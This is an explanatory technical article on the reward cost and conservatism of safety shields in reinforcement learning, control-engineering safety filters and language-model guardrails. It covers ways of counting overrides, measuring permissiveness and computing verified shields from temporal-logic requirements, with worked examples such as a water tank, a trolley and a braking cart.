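# What safety shields cost in reward: verified shields, hand-built rules and language model guardrails

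## What shields and guardrails do

A safety shield is a program that checks the actions of an automated decision-maker while it runs, and blocks or replaces those it classes as unsafe. Most research on shields belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an "agent" learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Control engineers use much the same device in robots and vehicles, and call it a safety filter. Companies that deploy language models put a related component, the guardrail, around the model to catch harmful requests and answers. Any of these devices can also block something harmless. A shield may make a delivery robot take a longer route than necessary, and a guardrail may refuse an innocent question. The size of that loss depends a good deal on how the device separates safe from unsafe, and on what happens after it blocks something.

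### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a parcel-delivery drone as its running example. The drone flies over a town divided into a grid of cells, some containing buildings. At each time step the drone is in a *state*, here the cell it occupies, and takes an *action*, which is to fly north, east, south or west. Wind makes the outcome uncertain, so the MDP includes a transition model, which gives the probability of every next state for each state and action. In one cell beside a building, flying north takes the drone to the next cell north with probability p, and into the building with probability 1 − p.

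"Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. If the drone's battery can run flat, the state has to include the battery's charge as well as the drone's cell.

Each action brings a *reward*, a single number. A designer might choose 10 for a delivery, 0 for an ordinary step and −20 for a crash. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

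R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the return of a task that never ends could be infinite without discounting.

With γ = 0.9, a delivery at step five adds 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, to the return, and a delivery at step eight adds about 4.3. A shield that forces the drone onto a detour three steps longer therefore lowers the return by about 1.6, even though the parcel still arrives. This reduction is the shield's *reward cost*, and it depends on the baseline, which here is a drone that always flies the short route without accident. If one flight in ten on the short route instead crashes at step five, that route's expected return falls to about 4.1, and the detour is better on reward alone.

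Shielding is one of three broad ways to make such an agent safe. Designers can instead put a penalty for unsafe actions into the reward, as with the −20 above, or track costs separately and train the agent to maximise reward while keeping its expected cost under a limit. Unlike both, a shield acts on each individual action from the first step of training, when the agent still has to try actions to discover their consequences.

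### Monitor, intervention and fallback

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews a scattered engineering literature on shields and finds the same three parts throughout. A *monitor* checks whether a proposed action is safe. An *intervention scheme* determines what to do about an unsafe one. A *fallback* is a safe behavior that the system can always resort to, such as braking to a halt. An *override* is one instance of the shield replacing the proposed action.

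Judging an action is harder than it looks, because an action can be harmless now and make a crash unavoidable later. Hsu and colleagues give the case of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. It would be a mistake, then, for the monitor to check only whether the drone has crashed. It has to check whether the drone stays within the *safe set*, the states from which some choice of actions can still avoid failure for ever. Some monitors look up a score that engineers computed in advance for each state. Others run a simulation at every step, and the simplest of these, model predictive shielding, works as follows:

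1. The monitor simulates the proposed action.
2. From the resulting state it simulates the fallback, say full braking.
3. If the simulated drone comes to rest without a collision within a set number of steps, the shield lets the proposed action through.
4. If not, the shield carries out the fallback, which passed this same test one step earlier.

The last step ensures that braking will work from every later state, provided that it works from the drone's starting state and the simulation is accurate. A weaker fallback makes the shield more cautious. With weak brakes, the test in step 3 fails more often, and Hsu and colleagues note that a poorly constructed fallback leads to frequent overrides.

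*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to intervene. A switching scheme leaves the proposed action alone until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then hands control to the fallback controller. In principle this restricts the agent least, but if the agent keeps pushing towards the edge, control switches back and forth and the motion becomes jerky. The other method solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find and apply the safe action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother motion.

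None of this ensures that the shielded machine is useful. Hsu and colleagues note that some customers might return a robot that never moves, even though it would never collide with anything.

### Before or after the choice

A shield can act at two points in the agent's loop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described both points and brought shields into reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems.

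A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. In current software the list is often a mask, which marks each action as allowed or not. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model, computes the mask from it and applies the mask during training, so the user never has to write or inspect the model. Mathematically, a pre-shield creates a new MDP without the unsafe actions, and the agent learns in it as it would in any other. However, the learning algorithm has to accept a mask, and some algorithms have no version that does.

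A *post-shield* checks the action an agent proposes and either forwards it or substitutes a safe one. This works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training and follows a fixed policy. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls pre-shielding action masking and post-shielding action replacement.

When a shield replaces an agent's action during training, the designer must decide which action to credit with the reward. Suppose the agent proposes north, the shield substitutes east, and a reward follows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting east, the action actually taken, since otherwise the link between actions and rewards breaks down. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for the agent to learn about north. It can record a punishment for north, and so learn to avoid it without crashing. Or it can credit north with the reward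 that east earned, in which case unsafe proposals may well become part of the final policy. The operator can't remove the shield after training under either scheme, because nothing guarantees that the agent has stopped proposing unsafe actions.

### What "verified" means

A *verified shield* comes with a mathematical proof. The proof holds only for the written requirement and the model of the environment that people supply.

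Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inlet valve, once switched, must keep its setting for three seconds. In their model, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres a second. From these requirements and the model, an algorithm derives a shield that, among other things, forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank, because three seconds at 2 litres a second add 6 litres.

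If a worn valve lets through 3 litres a second, the shield still permits opening it at 93 litres, 9 litres flow in, and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but the model it relied on was wrong about the valve. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system can violate the requirement only after the environment has behaved in a way that the model excludes.

Hsu and colleagues describe a safety guarantee as a claim that a particular system will not fail in a particular way under specified conditions, such as the terrain, the weather and the behaviour of others nearby. Critics sometimes object that such guarantees promise "absolute safety", an impossible standard, which Hsu and colleagues call a misinterpretation. Their reply seems right, but it means the guarantee depends on conditions that can be hard to secure. A shield may guarantee that a drone never enters a state labelled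 "collision" and still depend on a camera system to recognise a building. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in robots, adds that the shield needs up-to-date estimates of the state with justified error bounds, and corrective actions that the machine can perform. Operators also have to decide what happens if the system leaves the safe set anyway. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a preset action such as braking or landing, or whichever action carries the least risk.

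A *hand-built rule*, such as "brake if anything is closer than two metres", is quick to write and easy to understand, but it comes with no proof that it prevents collisions, even on stated assumptions. Suppose a ground robot slows by 1 metre per second every second when it brakes. At 1 metre per second it can stop in half a metre, so the rule makes it brake far too early, while at 3 metres per second it needs 4.5 metres, so the rule makes it brake too late. An engineer can add terms for speed and wet ground, but the rule still has no proof. Even so, a well-tuned rule may do better in practice than a shield computed from a poor model.

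*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the word "shield" only for mechanisms with formal guarantees, while the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses it for mechanisms constructed empirically.

### Guardrails on language models

A guardrail is a classifier or rule outside a language model that checks the model's input or output. An input guardrail examines the user's request before the model processes it. An output filter examines the text the model has written, before or while the user sees it. If the model can use tools, for instance to run code or make purchases, a guardrail may also check each tool call.

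*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrails in control engineers' terms, with a monitor, an intervention scheme and a fallback. OutGuard, the output filter in *Safe responses matter* (2026), is a clear example. Its monitor is a set of small classifiers that read the language model's internal activations at selected layers. Each classifier produces a score, the system compares each score with a threshold, and the classifiers vote. If the majority vote is "safe", the user sees the text. If it is "unsafe", the system intervenes by blocking the text. The fallback is whatever the user gets instead.

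Pandya and colleagues argue that existing guardrails typically have a monitor but no plan for getting back to safety, so they just refuse. Refusing may be good enough for a chatbot. But if a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at speed, refusing to act can itself cause the accident.

A *false positive* is a harmless request or answer that the guardrail flags as harmful, and a *false negative* is a harmful one that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Alarming words often cause false positives. For example, a filter that reacts to "kill" will flag a programmer's harmless question about how to kill a process on a computer. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tests its guardrail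 on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts of this kind, because flagging them leads to *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output and "permissive" if it passes every permitted one. A guard can easily be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, but it is difficult to be both.

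A shield makes a false positive when it overrides an action that would have been safe, and a false negative when it misses a danger. A verified shield with an absolute guarantee has no false negatives as long as its model's assumptions hold, but a cautious model causes false positives. A typical guardrail has no such proof, so its makers can only measure both error rates on test data.

The comparison between shields and guardrails is imperfect in two ways. First, everyone can agree on whether the drone has hit the building, but there is no agreed equivalent for text. Amer and colleagues observe that a content policy becomes a definite set of forbidden outputs only once someone specifies it, and people will specify "harmful medical advice" in different ways. Second, even a precisely specified policy may be impossible to enforce without errors. They prove that, for a model able to produce any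 string of text, an error-free guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases but not, in the idealised form they study, for a policy that forbids false statements or programs that do damage when run. The theorem puts no lower bound on the average error rate, so it doesn't imply that guardrails work badly in ordinary use.

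Text also lacks a transition model. The drone's shield can simulate the wind, but nobody has a comparable model of what a reader will do after reading a paragraph. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a perfect filter for an AI system's outputs to a person, but the filter requires solving a game between the system and the human exactly. Pandya and colleagues avoid this problem by defining failure by outcomes instead of wording. For example, a shopping assistant must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. They train their guardrails in simulators of driving and online shopping, where the consequences of an action can be measured in numbers.

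In this respect, tool calls are more like the drone's actions than like prose. Amer and colleagues show that if a policy explicitly names the harmful actions, a monitor that observes every action of a running program and can stop any of them enforces the policy exactly.

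## How conservatism is measured

A shield is conservative to the extent that it blocks behaviour that would have been safe. Researchers measure this in several ways, and two measures can rank the same pair of shields in opposite orders. Some measures describe the shield alone, while others describe what happened when a particular agent ran with it, so they depend on the agent. Neither kind measures lost reward directly.

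### The policies a shield leaves alone

The most exact definition concerns whole policies. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, treat a post-shield as a function. Its inputs are the history so far and the agent's choice of action, and its output is the choice that the machine carries out. Applying the shield to a policy π at every step produces a new policy, T(π). The shield *allows* π if

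T(π) = π

which means that it never changes anything π would do. Its permissiveness is then the set of all policies it allows, and the ideal is a set that contains every safe policy.

For an absolute requirement, such as never hitting a building, a shield can reach this ideal and still be safe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes how to build such a shield for a game between an agent and a hostile environment. The shield permits every action that leads to a state in the safe set and forbids the rest. As *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out, pre-shields and post-shields can both be built from this rule, so the choice between them need not affect how much safe behaviour the shield allows.

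Sets of policies are hard to compare. Heck and colleagues rank one shield above another if it allows every policy the other allows and more. If one shield closes a building's north corridor to a delivery robot and another closes the south corridor, neither ranks above the other, even if every delivery goes through the north corridor. A shield that allows every action, safe or not, ranks highest. A policy is also excluded from a shield's set whether the shield would override it once, in a rare state, or at every step.

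*Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) measures permissiveness with a number instead of a set. It considers strategies that leave several moves open, as a pre-shield does, and gives every move a weight. Blocking a move adds its weight to a running penalty, and the strategy's score is the highest penalty that any permitted course of play can reach. In the paper's small example, the permitted plays have penalties of 2 or 12, so the score is 12. Any two strategies can now be ranked, but the ranking depends on weights that somebody has to choose. A designer who knew how much reward each blocked move was worth could use that as the weight, but designers usually don't know this.

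### How much of the safe set survives

Computing the whole safe set is often impractical for a machine that moves continuously, so engineers use a part of it that they can prove safe. The size of that part is another measure of permissiveness. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) built shields of this kind in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, and later work has used them as a baseline.

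Zhu and colleagues start with a neural network that has already learned to control a machine, for example to keep an inverted pendulum upright. They make no attempt to prove anything about the network. Instead they search for a much simpler program that imitates it, with a heavy penalty for reaching unsafe states. For the pendulum, the search produced

a = −12.05η − 5.87ω

where η is the pendulum's angle, ω is its angular velocity and a is the control action. A solver then looks for a polynomial E with three properties:

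- E is positive at every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative at every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.

If such a polynomial exists, the program can never go from a starting state to an unsafe one, because E would have to rise on the way. When the solver can't find one that covers all the starting states, the method tries a smaller patch of them, then adds more programs and polynomials until the patches cover all the starting states. At run time, the shield uses the model to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. It allows the action if E is zero or negative in that state, and otherwise uses the program's action instead.

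The shield keeps the part of the safe set where E is zero or negative. In the first pendulum example from Zhu and colleagues, the system fails if its angle reaches 90 degrees or its angular velocity reaches 90 degrees per second. They found the region the shield keeps "substantially smaller" than the range this requirement permits. Yet the shield never overrode the network in simulation, evidently because the network's own actions kept the pendulum inside the region. The comparison also overstates the shield's conservatism, since the permitted range may include states outside the safe set. A fair comparison would use the full safe set, which Zhu and colleagues did not compute.

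The measure can also understate how much a shield interferes with the task. A shield that lets a robot enter 99 of the 100 cells in a warehouse seems very permissive, but if the blocked cell is the only doorway to the loading bay, the robot can't deliver anything.

Zhu and colleagues tested polynomials of higher degree, which can take more complicated shapes. Raising the degree from 4 to 8 cut the pendulum's overrides from 40,542 to 30,787, which they attributed to high-degree regions being more permissive. For a self-driving car, the same change cut overrides only from 128,851 to 123,671, and the shield's extra running time rose from about 7% to 27%. For a platoon of eight cars, the solver found no adequate region of degree 8 within two hours.

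### Counting overrides

Most experiments measure permissiveness by running an agent and recording how often the shield intervenes, for example as the share of proposed actions it allows. This share depends on the agent. In a simulated drone-delivery task, Heck and colleagues found that the same zero-risk shield allowed 16% of the actions of a greedy agent that ignored safety, 76.2% of those of an agent that acted at random, and 98.7% of those of an agent trained to be timid. A guardrail's false-positive rate similarly depends on which harmless requests the testers choose.

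A low share does not necessarily mean that the shield is too cautious. Without a shield, the greedy agent had a 91% chance of crashing, so there was good reason to block many of the actions it proposed.

Raw counts of overrides have the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues ran each of their systems 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps a run. The network driving the eight-car platoon failed in 40 runs without a shield, while the shield made 1,080 overrides, or 27 for every failure. Zhu and colleagues report that every one of those overrides happened in an unsafe state. After each correction the network chose another unsafe action, so the shield had to correct it several times in a row before the cars reached a situation that the network could handle. In a harder task, an oscillator with a filter attached, they counted 93,703 overrides and judged 74% of them effective in preventing an unsafe decision,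 which leaves roughly 24,000 that were not.

A high count can also result from a deliberate strategy. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) tested several policies with the same shield in a dosing task for type 1 diabetes. The shield capped the lasting effect of the doses and blocked doses that exceeded the remaining budget. The paper's own policy, MINT, activated the shield on 81% of steps, more than any other policy, because it deliberately kept the effect close to the cap. The budget part of the shield acted on only 14% of MINT's steps, against 51% and 59% for two rival policies that kept proposing doses that exceeded the budget. The total count alone would therefore make MINT look like the policy that most needed correction.

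### Necessary overrides: the Aegis study

Separating the overrides that prevented a failure from those that did not is an obvious refinement. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, built this distinction into the design of their shields. Their system, Aegis, produces a shield that is only a few lines long. For a pendulum that must stay within 30 degrees of upright, the shield first calculates a fallback command from the angle and the angular velocity:

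K = −1.913η + 0.989ω

The shield then compares K with the command c that the neural network proposes. The machine carries out K if the two differ by more than 0.22, and c otherwise. Unlike the shield of Zhu and colleagues, this one does not predict the next state.

Aegis finds the numbers in four stages:

1. It changes the machine's state and command by tiny amounts, observes the response, and fits a linear model of the motion.
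2. A standard method from control engineering, the linear-quadratic regulator, supplies a first version of the fallback. This method penalises both deviation from the desired state and large commands.
3. Aegis calculates the starting states from which the fallback would stay safe for ever, according to the linear model. If that set leaves out any required starting state, Aegis adjusts the fallback and checks again. The first pendulum fallback failed the check for a starting angle of 20 degrees and an angular velocity of 20 degrees per second.
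4. An optimiser tries different thresholds in simulation and looks for the one with the lowest value of

log(V + 1) − N / (I + 1)

where V is the number of safety violations, N is the number of necessary overrides and I is the number of all overrides. The score therefore punishes violations and favours a threshold at which most overrides are necessary.

In an Aegis shield, only the fallback is verified, and its proof assumes that the fallback controls the machine from the start. The threshold for switching to the fallback was tuned on simulated runs. A network could therefore stay within 0.22 of the fallback's command at every step and still, through many small differences, move the pendulum into a state that the proof does not cover. The earlier shields of Zhu and colleagues have proofs for both the fallback and the switch.

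Shi and colleagues compared the two on eight simulated systems: a quadcopter, two pendulums, two carts balancing a pole, two self-driving cars and a four-car platoon. Each system ran 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The networks alone violated the safety requirement in 7.9% of runs on average, and neither kind of shield let through a single violation. Aegis made 313 overrides per system on average and the baseline made 473. (A summary in the paper gives 384 for Aegis, but the counts for the individual systems average to 313.)

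Aegis had fewer overrides on every system, but the difference varied widely. It had 1,278 fewer in total, and 808 of those came from one of the two cart systems. On the platoon it had 17, compared with 18 for the other shield. Both shields rarely intervened, since 313 overrides in five million steps is about one step in 16,000.

In this study, an override is necessary if a violation would have happened without it, and unnecessary otherwise. By this test, the share of necessary overrides was on average 10.2% higher for Aegis than for the baseline. The test requires a hypothetical run in which the override did not happen, but the definition doesn't specify whether the shield stays on for the rest of that run. If it stays on, it may prevent a violation a moment later, which would make the skipped override look unnecessary. If it stays off, a failure much later in the run may make the same override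 look necessary. The number of necessary overrides also need not match the number of failures without a shield because, as Shi and colleagues note, each override sends the machine along a new path with its own dangers.

The share of necessary overrides also doesn't account for the dangers a shield misses. If a shield overrides the agent only once in a thousand runs, and that override is necessary, it gets a perfect score even if it fails to prevent fifty failures.

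More overrides do not necessarily mean more safety, because a badly set shield can apparently interfere more often while protecting less. When Shi and colleagues replaced the optimised threshold with random ones in a control experiment, the average number of overrides doubled to 642, and 11.7% of runs violated the requirement, compared with 7.9% without any shield.

Shi and colleagues measured how many steps each system took to settle into a steady state, but not reward. On average, the networks alone took 13.3 steps, the networks with Aegis took 23.6, and the fallback alone took 25.1. The shielded networks therefore lost most of their speed advantage over the fallback, even though Aegis made only about one override in every three runs. Shi and colleagues do not explain how so few overrides could add ten steps. They also give no settling time for networks with the baseline shield, so we can't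 tell whether making fewer overrides helped the machines.

### Splitting the reward cost

The most direct measure of conservatism is the loss of return against a stated baseline. In the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and in most cases learned better, so the measured loss was zero or negative. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) reports an average reward of 51.30 for a shielded system in one obstacle course, against 54.59 for a method that repairs the controller itself. This comparison doesn't show how an unshielded agent would have done. The shielded system also succeeded in 97% of runs, against 100% for the repair method, so failures may account for part of the gap in reward.

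Even with a clear baseline, a single figure mixes losses that have different causes. It helps to define four returns:

- V(free) is the best return possible with no safety requirement.
- V(best safe) is the best return of any policy that meets the requirement.
- V(best the shield allows) is the best return of any policy that the shield leaves unchanged.
- V(run) is the return that the shielded agent actually gets.

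The whole reward cost is then the sum of three differences:

V(free) − V(run) = [V(free) − V(best safe)] + [V(best safe) − V(best the shield allows)] + [V(best the shield allows) − V(run)]

The first bracket is the reward lost to the requirement itself, which would be lost even with a perfect shield. The middle bracket is the reward lost because the shield restricts the agent more than necessary, and only this bracket measures conservatism. The last bracket is the reward lost to imperfect learning, when the shield allows a better policy than the one the agent follows.

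For example, a robot might choose a speed at every step. Going fast earns a reward of 3 but can cause a failure. Going medium earns 2, going slow earns 1, and both are safe. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Ignoring the consequences of any failure, always going fast is therefore worth 30, medium 20 and slow 10. If the robot must never risk a failure, V(free) is 30 and V(best safe) is 20.

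A *narrow* shield blocks only the fast speed, and a *broad* shield blocks fast and medium. Both replace a blocked speed with slow. A robot trained without a shield proposes fast at every step, while a robot trained with one has learned the best speed its shield allows.

| Shield | How the robot learned | Return | Overrides | Price of the requirement | Over-restriction | Imperfect learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
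| Narrow | Without the shield | 10 | Every step | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Narrow | With the shield | 20 | None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad | Without the shield | 10 | Every step | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Broad | With the shield | 10 | None | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Counting overrides captures none of the return lost to the broad shield once the robot has learned with that shield in place. The robot never proposes medium, so the shield never blocks it, and the robot loses half of the safely available return with no overrides. The narrow shield has no over-restriction, but if the robot learned without it, the shield overrides the robot at every step.

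Measuring the return as well as the overrides does not always distinguish the narrow shield from the broad one. For a robot that learned without a shield, both shields produce the same return and the same number of overrides. The difference appears only when the robot learns again with each shield in place.

The reward also depends on the fallback. If the narrow shield substituted medium instead of slow, it would allow the same policies, but the robot that learned without it would earn 20 instead of 10, still with an override at every step. "Imperfect learning" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the last bracket, since part of that loss can come from a poor fallback.

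The requirement may also not reduce reward, as with the drone whose short route was so risky that the detour earned more. Likewise, if going fast ends the robot's work one time in ten, always going fast is worth only 3 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 15.8, and medium speed earns the most reward even without the requirement.

With a verified shield, over-restriction can't be negative as long as the model is right, because every policy the shield allows is safe. A hand-built rule may allow unsafe policies that earn more than any safe one, which makes its over-restriction negative. In the original example, if a rule lets the robot go fast, the best policy it allows is worth 30 and its over-restriction is −10. The apparent gain comes from breaking the requirement, so a figure for conservatism means little without a failure rate.

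V(best safe) is the hardest of the four returns to find. An algorithm can compute it exactly in a small model. For a large system, researchers can train agents and use the best safe one they find, but a better one may exist, so they may underestimate over-restriction. They also have to decide whether "safe" means safe in the model or safe in the world. If the wind is stronger in the model than in reality, a shield can allow every policy that is safe in the model and still keep a drone away from streets where it could fly safely. The shield's over-restriction is then zero if "safe" means safe in the model, but it may be large if "safe" means safe in the world.

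## How a verified shield is computed and where its caution comes from

An algorithm computes a verified shield from a safety requirement and a model of the environment. It works out which states are safe and which actions keep the system in them. If the shield also blocks harmless actions, that excess caution comes from how people wrote the requirement, simplified the environment or limited what the shield can observe, not from the calculation itself.

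### From requirement to game

An algorithm needs an exact requirement, so researchers usually write it in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", F means "now or at some later step", and U means "until". For the hot-water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues write the ban on running dry or overflowing as

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

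where ∧ means "and". They express the rule that a valve must stay open for three seconds after opening as

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Whenever the valve opens, it must stay open for at least three steps.

Their shields enforce only *safety* requirements. If a system breaks such a requirement, it does so at a definite moment, such as when a tank overflows. "The parcel arrives eventually", or F(delivered), is not a safety requirement, because a drone that has not yet delivered the parcel still might. The algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that follows the system step by step and enters an error state when the requirement is broken. The automaton also records the history that the formula depends on, such as how long the valve has been open.

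Computing the shield also requires an *abstraction*, a simplified model of the environment. It must include everything the real environment can do, but it may also include behavior that is impossible there. The shield needs much less detail than the agent. The tank's agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, while the shield needs only the level, the valve setting and the limits on flow. For the tank, the automaton and the abstraction together form a game with 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in less than a second.

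The algorithm computes the shield by solving a game in which the rest of the world is the opponent. The controller chooses actions, the opponent chooses any outcome that the abstraction permits, and the opponent wins if the system ever breaks the requirement. The algorithm does not use probabilities, so a gust of wind that comes once in a million steps counts as much as one that comes every other step.

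The algorithm solves the game by removing states in rounds. It starts with S₀, the set of all states that are not failures themselves, and each round produces a smaller set:

Sₙ₊₁ = the states in Sₙ where some action leads only to states in Sₙ, whatever the opponent does

When a round removes nothing, the algorithm stops. The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is in that set.

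### A trolley on a slippery floor

Suppose a trolley rolls along a track towards a wall. Its state is the number of free cells ahead (0 to 3) and its speed (0 to 3 cells per step), which makes 16 states. At each step the controller can brake, hold or speed up, changing the speed by −1, 0 or +1. The trolley then moves as many cells as its new speed. The track is slippery, so a moving trolley may slide one cell further, and the opponent decides whether it does.

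In the first round the algorithm removes five states. At speed 2 with one free cell, for example, braking reduces the speed to 1, but a slide takes the trolley two cells forward and into the wall. In the second round it removes one more state, speed 3 with three free cells. The trolley can brake there without hitting the wall at once, but it ends up at speed 2 with one free cell or none, and the first round removed both of those states. The third round changes nothing. The table shows the actions that the shield allows in the ten remaining states.

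| Speed | No free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 free cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay | Stay | Stay, speed up | Stay, speed up |
| 1 | Brake | Brake | Brake, hold | Brake, hold |
| 2 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 1 | Brake | Brake |
| 3 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 |

On a dry floor, the same algorithm would keep 12 states and let a trolley at speed 1 with three free cells accelerate.

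On the slippery floor, once a trolley is one cell short of the wall, the shield never lets it move again, because it might slide into the wall. If the loading bay is in the last cell, the trolley can reach it only by sliding there from two cells away. Every action the shield blocks could cause a crash, but if slides are rare, the trolley misses nearly all its deliveries.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have "minimal interference", meaning that a shield blocks an action only if it would be risky in some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far. The real environment may be a different one where the action is safe, such as a dry floor where nothing slides. The proof that a perfect shield loses no reward beyond what the requirement makes unavoidable also holds only relative to the model.

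### Coarse cells

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the abstraction usually groups them into cells. The shield treats all states in a cell alike, so it can allow an action only if that action is safe in every one of them.

A cart that approaches a wall at 4 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs 16 / 4 = 4 m to stop (the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate). If each cell covers 1 m of track and 1 m/s of speed, the cart's cell includes speeds up to 5 m/s, for which the stopping distance is 25 / 4 = 6.25 m. The shield must also allow for a position up to 1 m nearer the wall, so it may require as much as 7.25 m of clearance. With cells of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s, it must allow for 4.1 m/s and requires about 4.3 m.

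These figures come from rounding the cart's state once, but the game rounds it again at every step. Suppose the controller acts every tenth of a second, so one step of braking reduces the speed by 0.2 m/s. A cart at 4.9 m/s slows to 4.7 m/s, which is still in the cell from 4 to 5 m/s. In the game with the larger cells, the opponent can therefore keep the cart in that speed cell indefinitely while it moves closer to the wall. The same happens in the slowest cell, which covers both a cart at rest and one at 0.9 m/s, so the algorithm eventually removes every cell. To avoid this, one step of braking must always take the cart into a slower cell, and a cart at rest needs its own cell.

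*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the algorithm removes every cell although there is hardly any danger. The system circles a central obstacle, so it can never hit the obstacle if it starts clear of it. On a four-by-four grid, however, each cell contains some point from which the system moves into a cell already removed, so the algorithm eventually removes them all. The same problem occurred with a cart balancing a pole, where a 20-by-20 grid produced no shield but a 30-by-30 grid produced a usable one.

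### The price of finer cells

Making cells ten times narrower multiplies their number by 100 in two dimensions and by 10,000 in four. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes shields on such grids. For a task where a ball must be kept bouncing by hitting it from time to time, the tool used 1.43 million cells and took 218 seconds. Coarser grids gave a less permissive shield or one with no safe actions. A shield for a voltage converter took 1,430 seconds with only 136,800 cells. The converter's actions have highly random outcomes, so the tool simulated each one 20 times from every sampled state.

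The tool achieves even these times only by simulating a few starting points in each cell instead of calculating every cell that the system could reach. For an earlier version of the ball task, simulation took 19 minutes and the full calculation took 41 hours. But simulations can miss an outcome, and the shield may then allow an action that it should block. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested the finished shields and saw no unsafe runs in 10,000 trials, which is strong evidence of safety but not a proof.

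Better coordinates can save far more computation than a faster algorithm. While the ball is in the air, its height and velocity change but its mechanical energy stays the same. In their 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues replaced height with energy, which reduced the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

They also measured the effect on reward in a task where a satellite collects targets while avoiding obstacles. The agent's return was 1.123 without a shield, 0.786 with a shield computed on a rectangular grid, and 1.499 with a shield computed in polar coordinates (angle and distance from the centre). Both shields enforced the same requirement. The rectangular-grid shield blocked a wide area around the central obstacle where the satellite could have flown safely, which probably explains part of the difference between the two. Chance in training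 may explain some of it too, since the paper gives only one figure for each combination.

A coarse abstraction does not always reduce reward. In a driving experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield's abstraction recorded only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, in an arena 480 pixels wide. The shielded agent never crashed, and it still learned faster than the unshielded one.

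### Worst-case disturbances and limited observation

The tank's 93-litre limit for opening the valve is based on the highest inflow and no outflow. When inflow and outflow are both at the middle of their ranges, 1.5 litres a second flow in and 0.5 flow out, so the tank gains only 3 litres in three seconds. Opening the valve at 95 litres would then be harmless, but the shield still blocks it.

Planning for the worst case can still help an agent learn. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, agents had to cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. Agents with shields computed against an adversary earned high rewards early in training and had few safety violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it violated the safety requirement throughout training. The paper's explanation is that shielded agents could concentrate on the task instead of learning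 to avoid lava by trial and error.

Limited observation makes a shield more cautious because it can allow only actions that are safe in every state the system might be in. Suppose the trolley's sensor can't distinguish speed 1 from speed 2. With three free cells, holding is safe at speed 1 but not at speed 2, so the shield allows only braking.

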